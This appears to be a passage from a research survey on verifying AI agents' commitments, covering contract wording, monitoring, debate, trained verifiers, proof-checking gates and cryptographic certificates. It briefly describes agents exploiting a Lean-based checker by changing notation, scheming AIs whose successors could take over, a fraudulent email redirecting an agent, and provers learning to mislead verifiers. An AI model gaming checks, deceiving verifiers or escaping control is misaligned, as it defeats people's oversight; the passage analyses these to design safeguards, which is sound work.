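*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested narrow and open wording in a board game where language models need each other's colored chips to reach a goal. In one version, a judge model turns the players' agreement into a list of squares and the payments due on them, and a program enforces the list. In another, the agreement remains a conversation, and the judge rereads it every turn to decide whether it covers the proposed move. The program cannot enforce anything missing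 from the list, while enforcement in the second version depends on how the judge interprets the conversation.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) examines AI agents that operate their users' accounts on online platforms. A contract cannot fully settle in advance how such an agent may act, because interfaces, agents' abilities, security threats and regulations keep changing. It therefore matters who decides the cases the contract leaves open. If the platform has an unconditional veto, users and agents may invest too little. If users have an unconditional right to delegate, their agents may neglect the burdens they place on the platform and others. As a compromise, the paper proposes protecting only agents that meet verifiable safety and accountability requirements.

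The same question arises for the floor. Suppose the units are shares in a company that later splits each share into two, so that 40 shares are worth half as much as before. If the agent's owner is allowed to reinterpret "40 units", it can back out of the commitment, and if the counterpart is allowed to, it can lower the floor.

### Disguised offers and unseen defections

Even a harness that reads every message correctly may miss a breach. Suppose an agent commits to never accepting less than 40 units in a division of 100. If it and a counterpart instead divide the 100 units in ten bargains of 10, the agent can accept 3 units each time and end up with 30 without violating the commitment as written. A floor of 40% in every bargain prevents this, but the counterpart can still offer 45 of 100 units and sell the agent worthless data for 15 in a separate deal, which again leaves the agent with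 30.

A stricter commitment would require the agent's balance, meaning everything it receives from the counterpart minus everything it pays, to be at least 40% of the total. This would block both tricks, but it would also forbid honest trade. If the data is really worth 15 units, the agent has lost nothing by buying it, yet its balance of 30 violates the commitment. The owner has to ban such purchases or have someone appraise them, and the verifier needs to see all dealings between the agent and the counterpart.

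Retaliation has a different problem, which economists call imperfect monitoring. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, the members of a cartel observe only the market price. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold more than agreed, or just that demand was weak. The members deter cheating by starting a price war whenever the price falls too far, so price wars break out even though nobody cheats.

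A policy can react only to what it observes. If some defections look exactly like cooperation, no policy can punish every defection without also punishing some cooperation. The owner can instead claim that the policy defects after every *reported* defection, which a verifier can check because the report is part of the input. Sajja and colleagues, for example, define a contracting agent that complies until it observes a violation by the other side and then protects itself.

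The harm this wording does depends on how accurate the reports are. Suppose 5% of reports are wrong, and the other player defects in 100 of 10,000 rounds. The policy receives correct reports of 95 defections and false reports of another 495, so 84% of its punishments follow rounds in which the other player cooperated. If two tit-for-tat players both rely on such reports, a single error can start a long series of retaliations, and in the long run each player cooperates half the time.

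A more patient policy could retaliate only when at least two of the last three reports show a defection. A player who always cooperates would face retaliation in only 0.7% of rounds. But a player who defects in every third round would face it in only about 9%, so wording that protects cooperators also lets players defect more often without retaliation.

The meaning of "defection" may be unclear too. If a supplier delivers 97 of 100 crates, it may have kept three or lost them on the way. The parties could define defection as delivering fewer than 95 crates by the warehouse's count, but the supplier could then keep five crates every time.

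### Delegates, successors and copies

A certified policy may refuse 30 units while its owner lets another agent accept them. The owner can prevent this by tying the commitment to something every deal requires, such as a signature from its cryptographic key. A small program would sign only deals that give the owner at least 40 units, which would bind any agent that needs the key. The counterpart still has to be sure that no other key can sign a valid deal, and the owner can no longer make an exception when one would be sensible.

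Limits on resources can also extend to delegates. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes conservation laws for the resources that agents pass to other agents, and reports 100% compliance in tests of delegation. For the floor, we could treat the 60 units that an agent may concede as a budget. The agent could give two delegates 30 units each but not 40 each, so it keeps at least 40 units however it divides the work. A budget can stop delegates from conceding too much, but it cannot make anyone retaliate.

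A threat to punish defection stops working if the owner can replace the agent before the punishment. Wyse and colleagues note that people can start and terminate AI agents at will, so the agents may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs. An owner can also defect through a new agent while the old one keeps a clean record. The threat could instead cover every agent with the same owner, but then agents would have to reveal who owns them, and an owner might be punished for what a stolen agent did.

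Nobody can verify today that all of an owner's future policies will retaliate, because those policies do not exist yet. The owner can instead commit to an update rule that lets a new policy take control only after a verifier has established that it will also retaliate. If the first policy keeps the commitment and every update follows the rule, all later policies keep it too. The rule must also cover modified copies, since a certificate for the old weights does not apply to new ones. However, the owner cannot quickly repair a dangerous fault unless it reserves an emergency exception, which it could abuse.

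Successors also matter for agreements between people and AI systems. According to Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, deals with an AI that works against its developers are most likely to be useful if the AI is unlikely either to take over or to create a successor that shares its interests and could take over. An AI that could create such a successor might keep all its promises and leave the successor to do what the AI had promised not to do.

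### The mechanism and its context

According to a contributor to an AI safety forum, any verification requires trust in both the kernel, which is the mechanism that does the checking, and the context, which is everything else that must be true for the result to mean what people think it means. For example, a child who promises not to play a video game during exam week might lock the game in a safe with a timer. The parents can inspect the safe, but they still have to trust the child not to play at a friend's house.

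Two cryptocurrency failures illustrate the difference. The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, lost about $50 million in 2016 when attackers exploited a bug that formal verification might have caught. In 2022, the currency system Terra lost about $45 billion in market value within a week, although its program worked as designed. Its value depended on investors' confidence, which no proof about the program could guarantee.

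Solvers, digests and proof systems belong to the kernel, while split offers, false reports and uncertified delegates are failures of context. Narrower wording moves some, but never all, of the context into the kernel, where a verifier can check it. For instance, the signature program makes delegates harmless only if there is no second key.

### Why an arbitrator breaks the usual proofs

The parties could also keep the broad wording, "never accept a deal worth less than 40", and let a human arbitrator decide what each deal is worth. They might name the arbitrator in their contract. Suppose the policy has made 10,000 deals in tests, and its developer claims all of them were worth at least 40. The counterpart would like to check this without paying for 10,000 judgments.

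In an interactive proof, the arbitrator acts as an oracle. The sum-check protocol does not work with an oracle because its last step requires the verifier to evaluate the violation polynomial at a random point. In the earlier example, the variable for "a deadline is close" had the value 7 at that point. An arbitrator can judge a deal with or without a close deadline, but no deal has the value 7 for that variable. Chen and colleagues explain that standard interactive proofs require the whole computation in mathematical form, which nobody has for human judgment.

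Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that this problem has no general solution. Their result rules out short arguments for the correctness of computations that query a random oracle, an idealized function with unpredictable answers. Chen and colleagues give the intuition that if the result of a computation depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every answer. A developer who misreports one of the 10,000 deals has a 98% chance of getting past a counterpart who rechecks 200 of them at random. To catch the lie 95% of the time, the counterpart would have to recheck 9,500.

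### Results that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Their argument system for such computations works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and commits to the record with a tree of hashes.
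2. It gives a short cryptographic argument that the computation produces the claimed result if the recorded answers are correct.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the spot checks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. If fewer are false, the false answers cannot change the result. Chen and colleagues state that the error of one run is at most 1/2. They also give proof systems that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

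The table compares how many oracle queries the verifier makes. The examples use ε = 1% and an error of about one in a million (σ = 20). The first two examples leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Computation | Verifier's queries | Example | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with questions that do not depend on earlier answers | About σ/ε | 2,000 | Every prover |
| Robust, with questions in d stages that depend on earlier answers | About σd/ε | 4,000 for two stages | Every prover |
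| Robust, with either kind of question | 2/ε per run | 4,000 in 20 runs | Provers with limited computing power |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | 1 | Provers with limited computing power |

None of these numbers grows in proportion to the number of deals. With a million deals instead of 10,000, 4,000 judgments would still be enough for the argument system. But the developer has to get a judgment on every deal to produce the record.

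The developer's appraisers must also agree with the arbitrator on almost every deal. If they disagree on 2% of deals, an honest developer passes all 200 spot checks with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. The counterpart could allow a few disagreements, but then some lies would pass too.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a human verifier who makes mistakes, whereas Chen and colleagues treat human judgments as the definition of what is correct. With such a verifier, each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. The paper shows that a series of small checks can keep both error rates low where one large check would not, provided that the small checks are sufficiently easier for a person. Its simulations used only language models, so they do not show how reliable people would be.

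### Why "never" is not robust

We can tell from Chen and colleagues' definition which wordings of a commitment their robust protocols can handle, though they do not discuss commitments. Let k be the number of deals, out of the 10,000, that the arbitrator would value below 40.

- "Never" is true only if k = 0. Changing one answer makes k = 1 and the claim false. A robust computation has to withstand at least one changed answer, so "never" does not qualify.
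- "In at least 99% of cases" is true if k is at most 100. If k is exactly 100, one changed answer can still overturn the result.
- With a margin, the claim can qualify. Suppose k is either at most 50 or at least 150. Changing up to 49 answers cannot move k across the limit of 100, so the computation is robust for ε = 0.49%. One run of the argument system then takes about 400 judgments.

Even if a counterpart cannot rule out values of k between 50 and 150, a successful check gives it evidence that fewer than about 1.5% of the deals broke the floor. For a simple count like this, it could learn about as much by having the arbitrator judge a random sample, without any prover. The protocols are more useful when the judgments build on one another, for example when one verdict determines the next question.

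A commitment to "always retaliate" fails for the same reason as a "never" commitment if an arbitrator decides which actions were defections. If the arbitrator changes one verdict, a response that was justified can count as a failure to retaliate.

Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but it does not solve the problem for "never" commitments, because a dishonest developer can choose which answers to falsify. Suppose five people judge each of the 10,000 deals. The developer can hide a breach by falsifying only three of the 50,000 answers, all about the same deal. The computation is therefore robust to only two changed answers, so ε is 2/50,000 and the verifier would need 2/ε = 50,000 judgments.

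Replacing the arbitrator with a fixed price list would work better. Chen and colleagues note that any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, and their protocol for this case does not require robustness. The developer could then prove that no deal was worth less than 40 *at the listed prices*, and the verifier would need only one query. But someone the verifier trusts has to evaluate the polynomial at a random point, which ordinarily means reading the whole list. The parties would also lose the arbitrator's judgment, so a counterpart could offer goods with a list price of 40 that nobody will buy.

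### Debate

A second prover can make the claim that something never happens checkable again. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. If one model claims that no deal was worth less than 40, its opponent only has to name one that was. The judge can then refute the claim by evaluating that one deal, however many deals there are.

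The counterpart then relies on the opponent to find and report the violation. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. A capable opponent might still miss an exception the developer had hidden with cryptography. An opponent that found the exception might prefer to exploit it in its own negotiations, so the counterpart would do better to pay an independent party for each violation that party reports. Dishonest debaters can also construct arguments whose flaws are very hard to find.

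Experiments give debate some support. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which judges were more accurate when two models debated than when the judges questioned a single model that was assigned the wrong answer half of the time. But *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) cites a study in which debate had only a limited advantage over a judge working alone.

### Verifiers that learn what to ask

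Hammond and Adam-Day let a neural network verifier learn from examples with known answers how to question its provers. They compared several protocols, including debate, a conversation with one prover, and one with two provers that share a goal but cannot talk to each other. In theory, training for the one-prover protocol leads to a valid interactive proof if it reaches a particular equilibrium and minimizes the verifier's worst-case error, but in practice they trained on average performance.

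Hammond and Adam-Day's main test was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Both conversational protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. When they ran each case ten times, the version with two cooperating provers had the fewest cases that the verifier got wrong every time.

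Some of these differences came from the training method. The verifier trained alone and the one trained in debate had learned to reject too many correct programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day sometimes replaced the verifier's guess with the true answer during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate. All protocols then failed consistently in fewer cases, and debate did particularly well.

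A trained verifier could question an agent about deals or defections that nobody knows how to define. But it would need many examples in which people had already decided whether an agent kept its commitment, and its measured accuracy would apply only to similar cases. An agent making a commitment also has a reason to look for cases the verifier gets wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods do not guarantee safety, and that training a prover partly to mislead a verifier could also make the prover better at manipulating people. For now, a trained verifier can provide evidence about whether an agent will keep a loosely worded commitment, but it cannot establish that the agent will never break it.

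## Can checking each action replace certifying the policy?

A counterpart does not need to know whether a policy would ever accept 30 if every acceptance has to pass through a gate that blocks such deals. The gate checks each action separately, regardless of how the agent chose it, so the agent can be an untested neural network, and its owner can retrain or replace it without a new certificate.

In the framework Ciliberto and colleagues developed, the agent must attach to each action a formal proof that the action respects an agreed contract. They adapted this from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which a program arrives with a proof of its safety and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

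### A travel contract

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, so the two sides sign a contract with three clauses:

- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
- Every hotel it books must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10.

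The family deposits €300 in advance. The agency receives the money once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses or 30 days pass, the family gets it back.

The clauses are in a formal language, but no formula can determine whether a hotel is good. When they sign, the parties choose an expert to answer such questions. Here the expert is a particular AI model, which uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews.

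The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds the deposit and the passport. It can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools, such as *book* and *sendPassport*. Each tool has a model that describes every state the system might pass through while the tool runs. The model includes changes that the tool does not cause, such as a hotel canceling a room. Each action then takes four steps:

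1. The agent requests a call, such as booking Hotel Aurora for up to €900, and attaches a proof.
2. The Airlock writes the statement that the proof has to establish. It says that in every situation consistent with what the agent can see, the model permits the call, and every state the call could lead to satisfies the clauses.
3. A proof checker (Lean, in this case) checks the proof against that statement.
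4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

Checking the statement for a booking takes a sum and a lookup. The money already committed plus the price of the new booking must not exceed €2,000, and the hotel's recorded rating must be at least 7.

In a sample session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so no proof exists. The agent asks the expert, which gives the hotel a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded 5. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to a fake visa office, and the Airlock rejects that call too. When the agent claims the €300 before the visa has arrived, the claim fails. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent proves it has met the goal, and the Airlock pays the agency without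 asking the family. The Airlock blocks the bad calls because they would require proof of a false statement, not because it detects the conflict of interest or the fraud.

The Airlock has to write the statement to be proved, because an agent that wrote its own could choose a trivial one. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents exploited a Lean-based submission system this way by changing the notation.

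A simpler gate could apply a fixed rule, such as a limit of €600 per night. That would keep the trip within budget, but it would also block one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which total only €1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that no safe gate with the same information and tool models can permit a call for which their statement is false. Their gate is therefore as permissive as any such gate can be, as long as the agent can find the proofs.

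Prices and bookings can change while the agent works on a proof. Between calls, the Airlock runs a control routine that reads the current state and can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Each proof must remain valid for a stated number of these control steps, after which it expires. When the deadline gets close, the routine ends the contract and starts the refund.

### What the theorems guarantee

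The theorems apply to every agent, including one that is malicious or under an attacker's control, and to every sequence of requests:

- The clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, even halfway through a call.
- The contract ends in at most one of three ways. It never starts, it pays out after the agent has reached the goal, or it terminates for an agreed reason.
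- If there is a deadline, the payout or termination begins by then. The theorems do not guarantee that it finishes, because a bank might fail to complete the transfer.

These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent "prove" that an unrated hotel qualifies |
| The tool models cover everything that can happen | The model of *book* leaves out a possible price change |
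| The Airlock and its control routine work as specified | The Airlock checks one booking and runs another |
| The Airlock's records match the world | A payment provider charges more than the recorded limit |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The contract requires a flight and a hotel, but not on matching dates |
| The expert's verdicts are good enough to rely on | A hotel writes its description to get a high rating from the AI model |
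| The agent has no other way to act | The agent sends the passport through its own internet connection |

None of these assumptions is about the agent's motives or reasoning, so the parties can examine them once and then use the same system with any agent.

To keep its records accurate, the Airlock has to record the maximum charge for a payment before it sends the instruction to the provider. If it recorded only receipts, the agent could overspend while earlier payments were still pending.

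Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested how well the framework works in practice. Open questions include whether agents can find proofs before they expire and whether people can write contracts that accurately express their intentions.

### Cryptographic proofs for single actions

Two other proposals from 2026 use cryptographic proofs, which can keep some of the agent's data private. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates a policy's rules into polynomials that equal 0 when an action complies and are positive otherwise. The condition "x = y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

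Suppose an agent may pay invoices only in full, and only to account 7 or account 9. If it pays an amount p to account a for an invoice of v, the rule becomes

(p − v)² + (a − 7)²·(a − 9)².

Paying 50 to account 9 for an invoice of 50 gives 0, so the payment complies. Paying the same amount to account 8 gives 1, so the payment breaks the rule. The agent attaches a short proof that the value is 0, and the verifier can check it without seeing the invoice. Gabbay reports no implementation or measurements. He also points out that a certificate does not show that the rule was wise or that the program translating it into polynomials has no bugs.

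*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a small prototype in which an agent publishes a hash of its plan. The agent then proves that it knows the secret behind its public identity, and that the plan and some private facts about the agent satisfy a fixed policy. A gateway checks the proof and rejects requests that are out of date or already accepted.

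In 20 runs on a desktop computer, the prototype took about 0.41 seconds to produce an 805-byte proof and 0.31 seconds to check it, including program startup. Proving a language model's inference with zkLLM takes far longer, because that proof covers the whole network and not just the request. The prototype's policy was also very simple, and more complex policies would take longer to prove.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández formally describe an important gap in the prototype. A valid proof shows that a request satisfies the policy, but not that the system then carries out the same request. An agent could get approval to accept 45 and then accept 30. Circumstances may also change between the check and the action. The Airlock closes this gap by holding the necessary credentials and running the approved call itself, but the parties then have to trust it to do so.

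### Training agents to find proofs

If a gate blocks every action that lacks a proof, an agent that cannot find proofs can do no harm, but it also cannot do anything useful. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) study how to train "self-proving models", which prove their answers to a fixed verifier, in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*.

On every input, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a small soundness error. The model's ability to prove its answers is guaranteed only on average. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β when inputs are drawn from a given distribution. Such a model is correct with probability at least β − s on that distribution.

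Amit and colleagues tested their training methods on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task whose answers have short proofs. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, for example, a model can supply the numbers −1 and 3, because

48·(−1) + 18·3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The verifier only has to check the sum and confirm that 6 divides both numbers. If the model answered 3 instead, no proof of this kind would exist, because every such sum is a multiple of 6.

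In the first training method, the model imitates records of exchanges in which the verifier accepted. In the second, the model attempts its own proofs, and training reinforces the successful ones. The second method works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with imitation.

When an agent behind a gate meets situations unlike those in its training, it may find fewer proofs and so get less done, but the gate still blocks every violation. If an agent finds a proof for 95% of the actions it needs, it has a 36% chance of completing 20 actions without getting stuck. One independent second attempt at each proof would raise that chance to 95%.

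### The floor of 40

Ciliberto and colleagues' framework suits the floor well, although they do not discuss bargaining. The contract needs a tool called *accept* and one clause saying that the agent accepts only offers of at least 40. Accepting an offer of 30 then has no valid proof, even if the policy chooses at random, recognizes tests or contains a hidden exception.

A single line of code could enforce a floor this simple. Proofs are more useful when the clause depends on many deals. Suppose two agents divide 100 units in ten bargains of 10, and one commits to never letting its share of the units divided so far fall below 40%. After five bargains, it has 25 of 50 units. It can prove that accepting 3 units in the next bargain leaves it with 28 of 60, or about 47%. A rule requiring at least 4 units in every bargain would block this deal, even though the agent could accept 3 units in all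 five remaining bargains and still end with 40 of 100. With a certificate like Gabbay's, the agent could conceivably prove that it had kept the commitment without revealing the individual deals, if a trusted record of them exists.

### Why blocking actions is not enough for retaliation

A gate can block an action but cannot make an agent act. If the other player defects and the policy selects "cooperate" anyway, the gate can reject that action, but the agent can still do nothing.

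In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied monitors that can only watch a program and stop it. As Ciliberto and colleagues explain, he showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because a violation has to show up in a finite record. They therefore cannot enforce "retaliate eventually", which is a liveness property. "Defect in the next round" is a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it, because if it stops the agent, the game may continue without the agent and the round may end without any retaliation.

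Whether a gate can enforce retaliation therefore depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. Suppose two companies exchange goods every month, and defecting means not shipping. If one company fails to ship, a gate can block the other's next shipment. This carries out the promised retaliation, even if the other company's agent would have preferred to forgive. But if the threat is to impose a fine or cancel a license, the agent has to act, and blocking its other actions does not make it carry out the threat.

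### Punishment held in custody

An agent can make such a threat enforceable by giving up control of the punishment in advance. The Airlock already holds the family's €300 and pays it out under agreed conditions. A similar arrangement could work for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. Both players deposit money and agree on which record counts as evidence of a defection.
2. After each round, the control routine reads the record.
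3. If the record shows that a player defected, the routine pays part of that player's deposit to the other.

Neither policy has to request the payment, so it no longer matters whether either is willing to retaliate. Ciliberto and colleagues mention automatic remedies of this kind but leave the design to future work. These remedies require a trigger that a program can recognize from the records. If recognizing a defection takes a difficult proof, someone has to find and submit it, and the victim has a reason to do so because it receives the money. The published theorems cover only one acting agent, so a contract that binds both players would need further analysis.

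The payment must be large enough to deter defection even if some reports are wrong. Suppose a player gains at most 2 units by defecting in a round, and 5% of reports are wrong in each direction. Defecting raises the chance of having to pay from 5% to 95%, so the payment must exceed 2/0.9, or about 2.2 units. A player who always cooperates would pay about 0.11 units per round because of false reports, but would get the same amount back on average if the other player also cooperated. To cover a payment in each of 200 rounds, each player would have to deposit more than 440 units.

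This arrangement needs the threatened player's consent, because that player has to make a deposit. If it refuses, the threatening player can place its own means of punishment in custody, such as the authority to cancel a license that the other player depends on. The threatening player must not be able to take this authority back, or it could call off the punishment. Even then, the Airlock can only issue the cancellation, and another organization may have to carry it out.

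Extortionists could use the same mechanism, so Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need additional approval or disclosure before an Airlock enforces them.

### Deals outside the gate

The guarantees can fail if the agent can act outside the Airlock. If it can also send email, for example, it might agree to 30 by email while the Airlock's records still show no deal below 40. Making the tool models allow for everything the agent might do by email would not help, because a violation would then be possible during any call, so no call would have a valid proof.

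Even if the agent is isolated, its owner can still accept 30 over the phone. To prevent this, the Airlock would need to hold the only key that can sign a valid deal, as with the signing program for delegates, or hold the goods themselves. Ciliberto and colleagues use custody this way to protect resources from people and services outside the Airlock.

Information can also leak out even if the Airlock checks every action. If an outside company runs the agent's AI model, that company sees everything the agent reads, which could include the owner's plans for the negotiation.

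### Who can run the gate?

In the travel example, anyone can host the Airlock, even the agency. The Airlock's software is open, and both parties check which version is running through remote attestation, in which a computer's processor certifies the program it has loaded. The parties then have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and rival governments might refuse to if one of them could influence that company.

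Cryptographic proofs reduce this reliance only partly. According to Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, an attacker who takes over their gateway can reuse old requests but cannot make a proof for one request valid for another. But the attacker could also make the gateway ignore the proofs and approve any request.

A bargaining floor, like the house buyer's bet, is useless if the two sides can agree to cancel it, so neither can be trusted to run the gate. They might also bribe an outside operator, since they have 100 units to share if the deal goes through. The travel contract is different because little harm is done if the family and the agency agree to override a clause.

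Several independent operators would be harder to bribe than one. Suppose three operators each hold part of the signing key. If all three must approve every deal, the floor holds as long as one of them is honest, but one dishonest operator can block every deal. If a punishment is held in custody, requiring all three to approve it would let one bribed operator prevent it, while requiring only one would let any operator trigger it without a defection. Requiring two of the three protects against one dishonest operator in each case.
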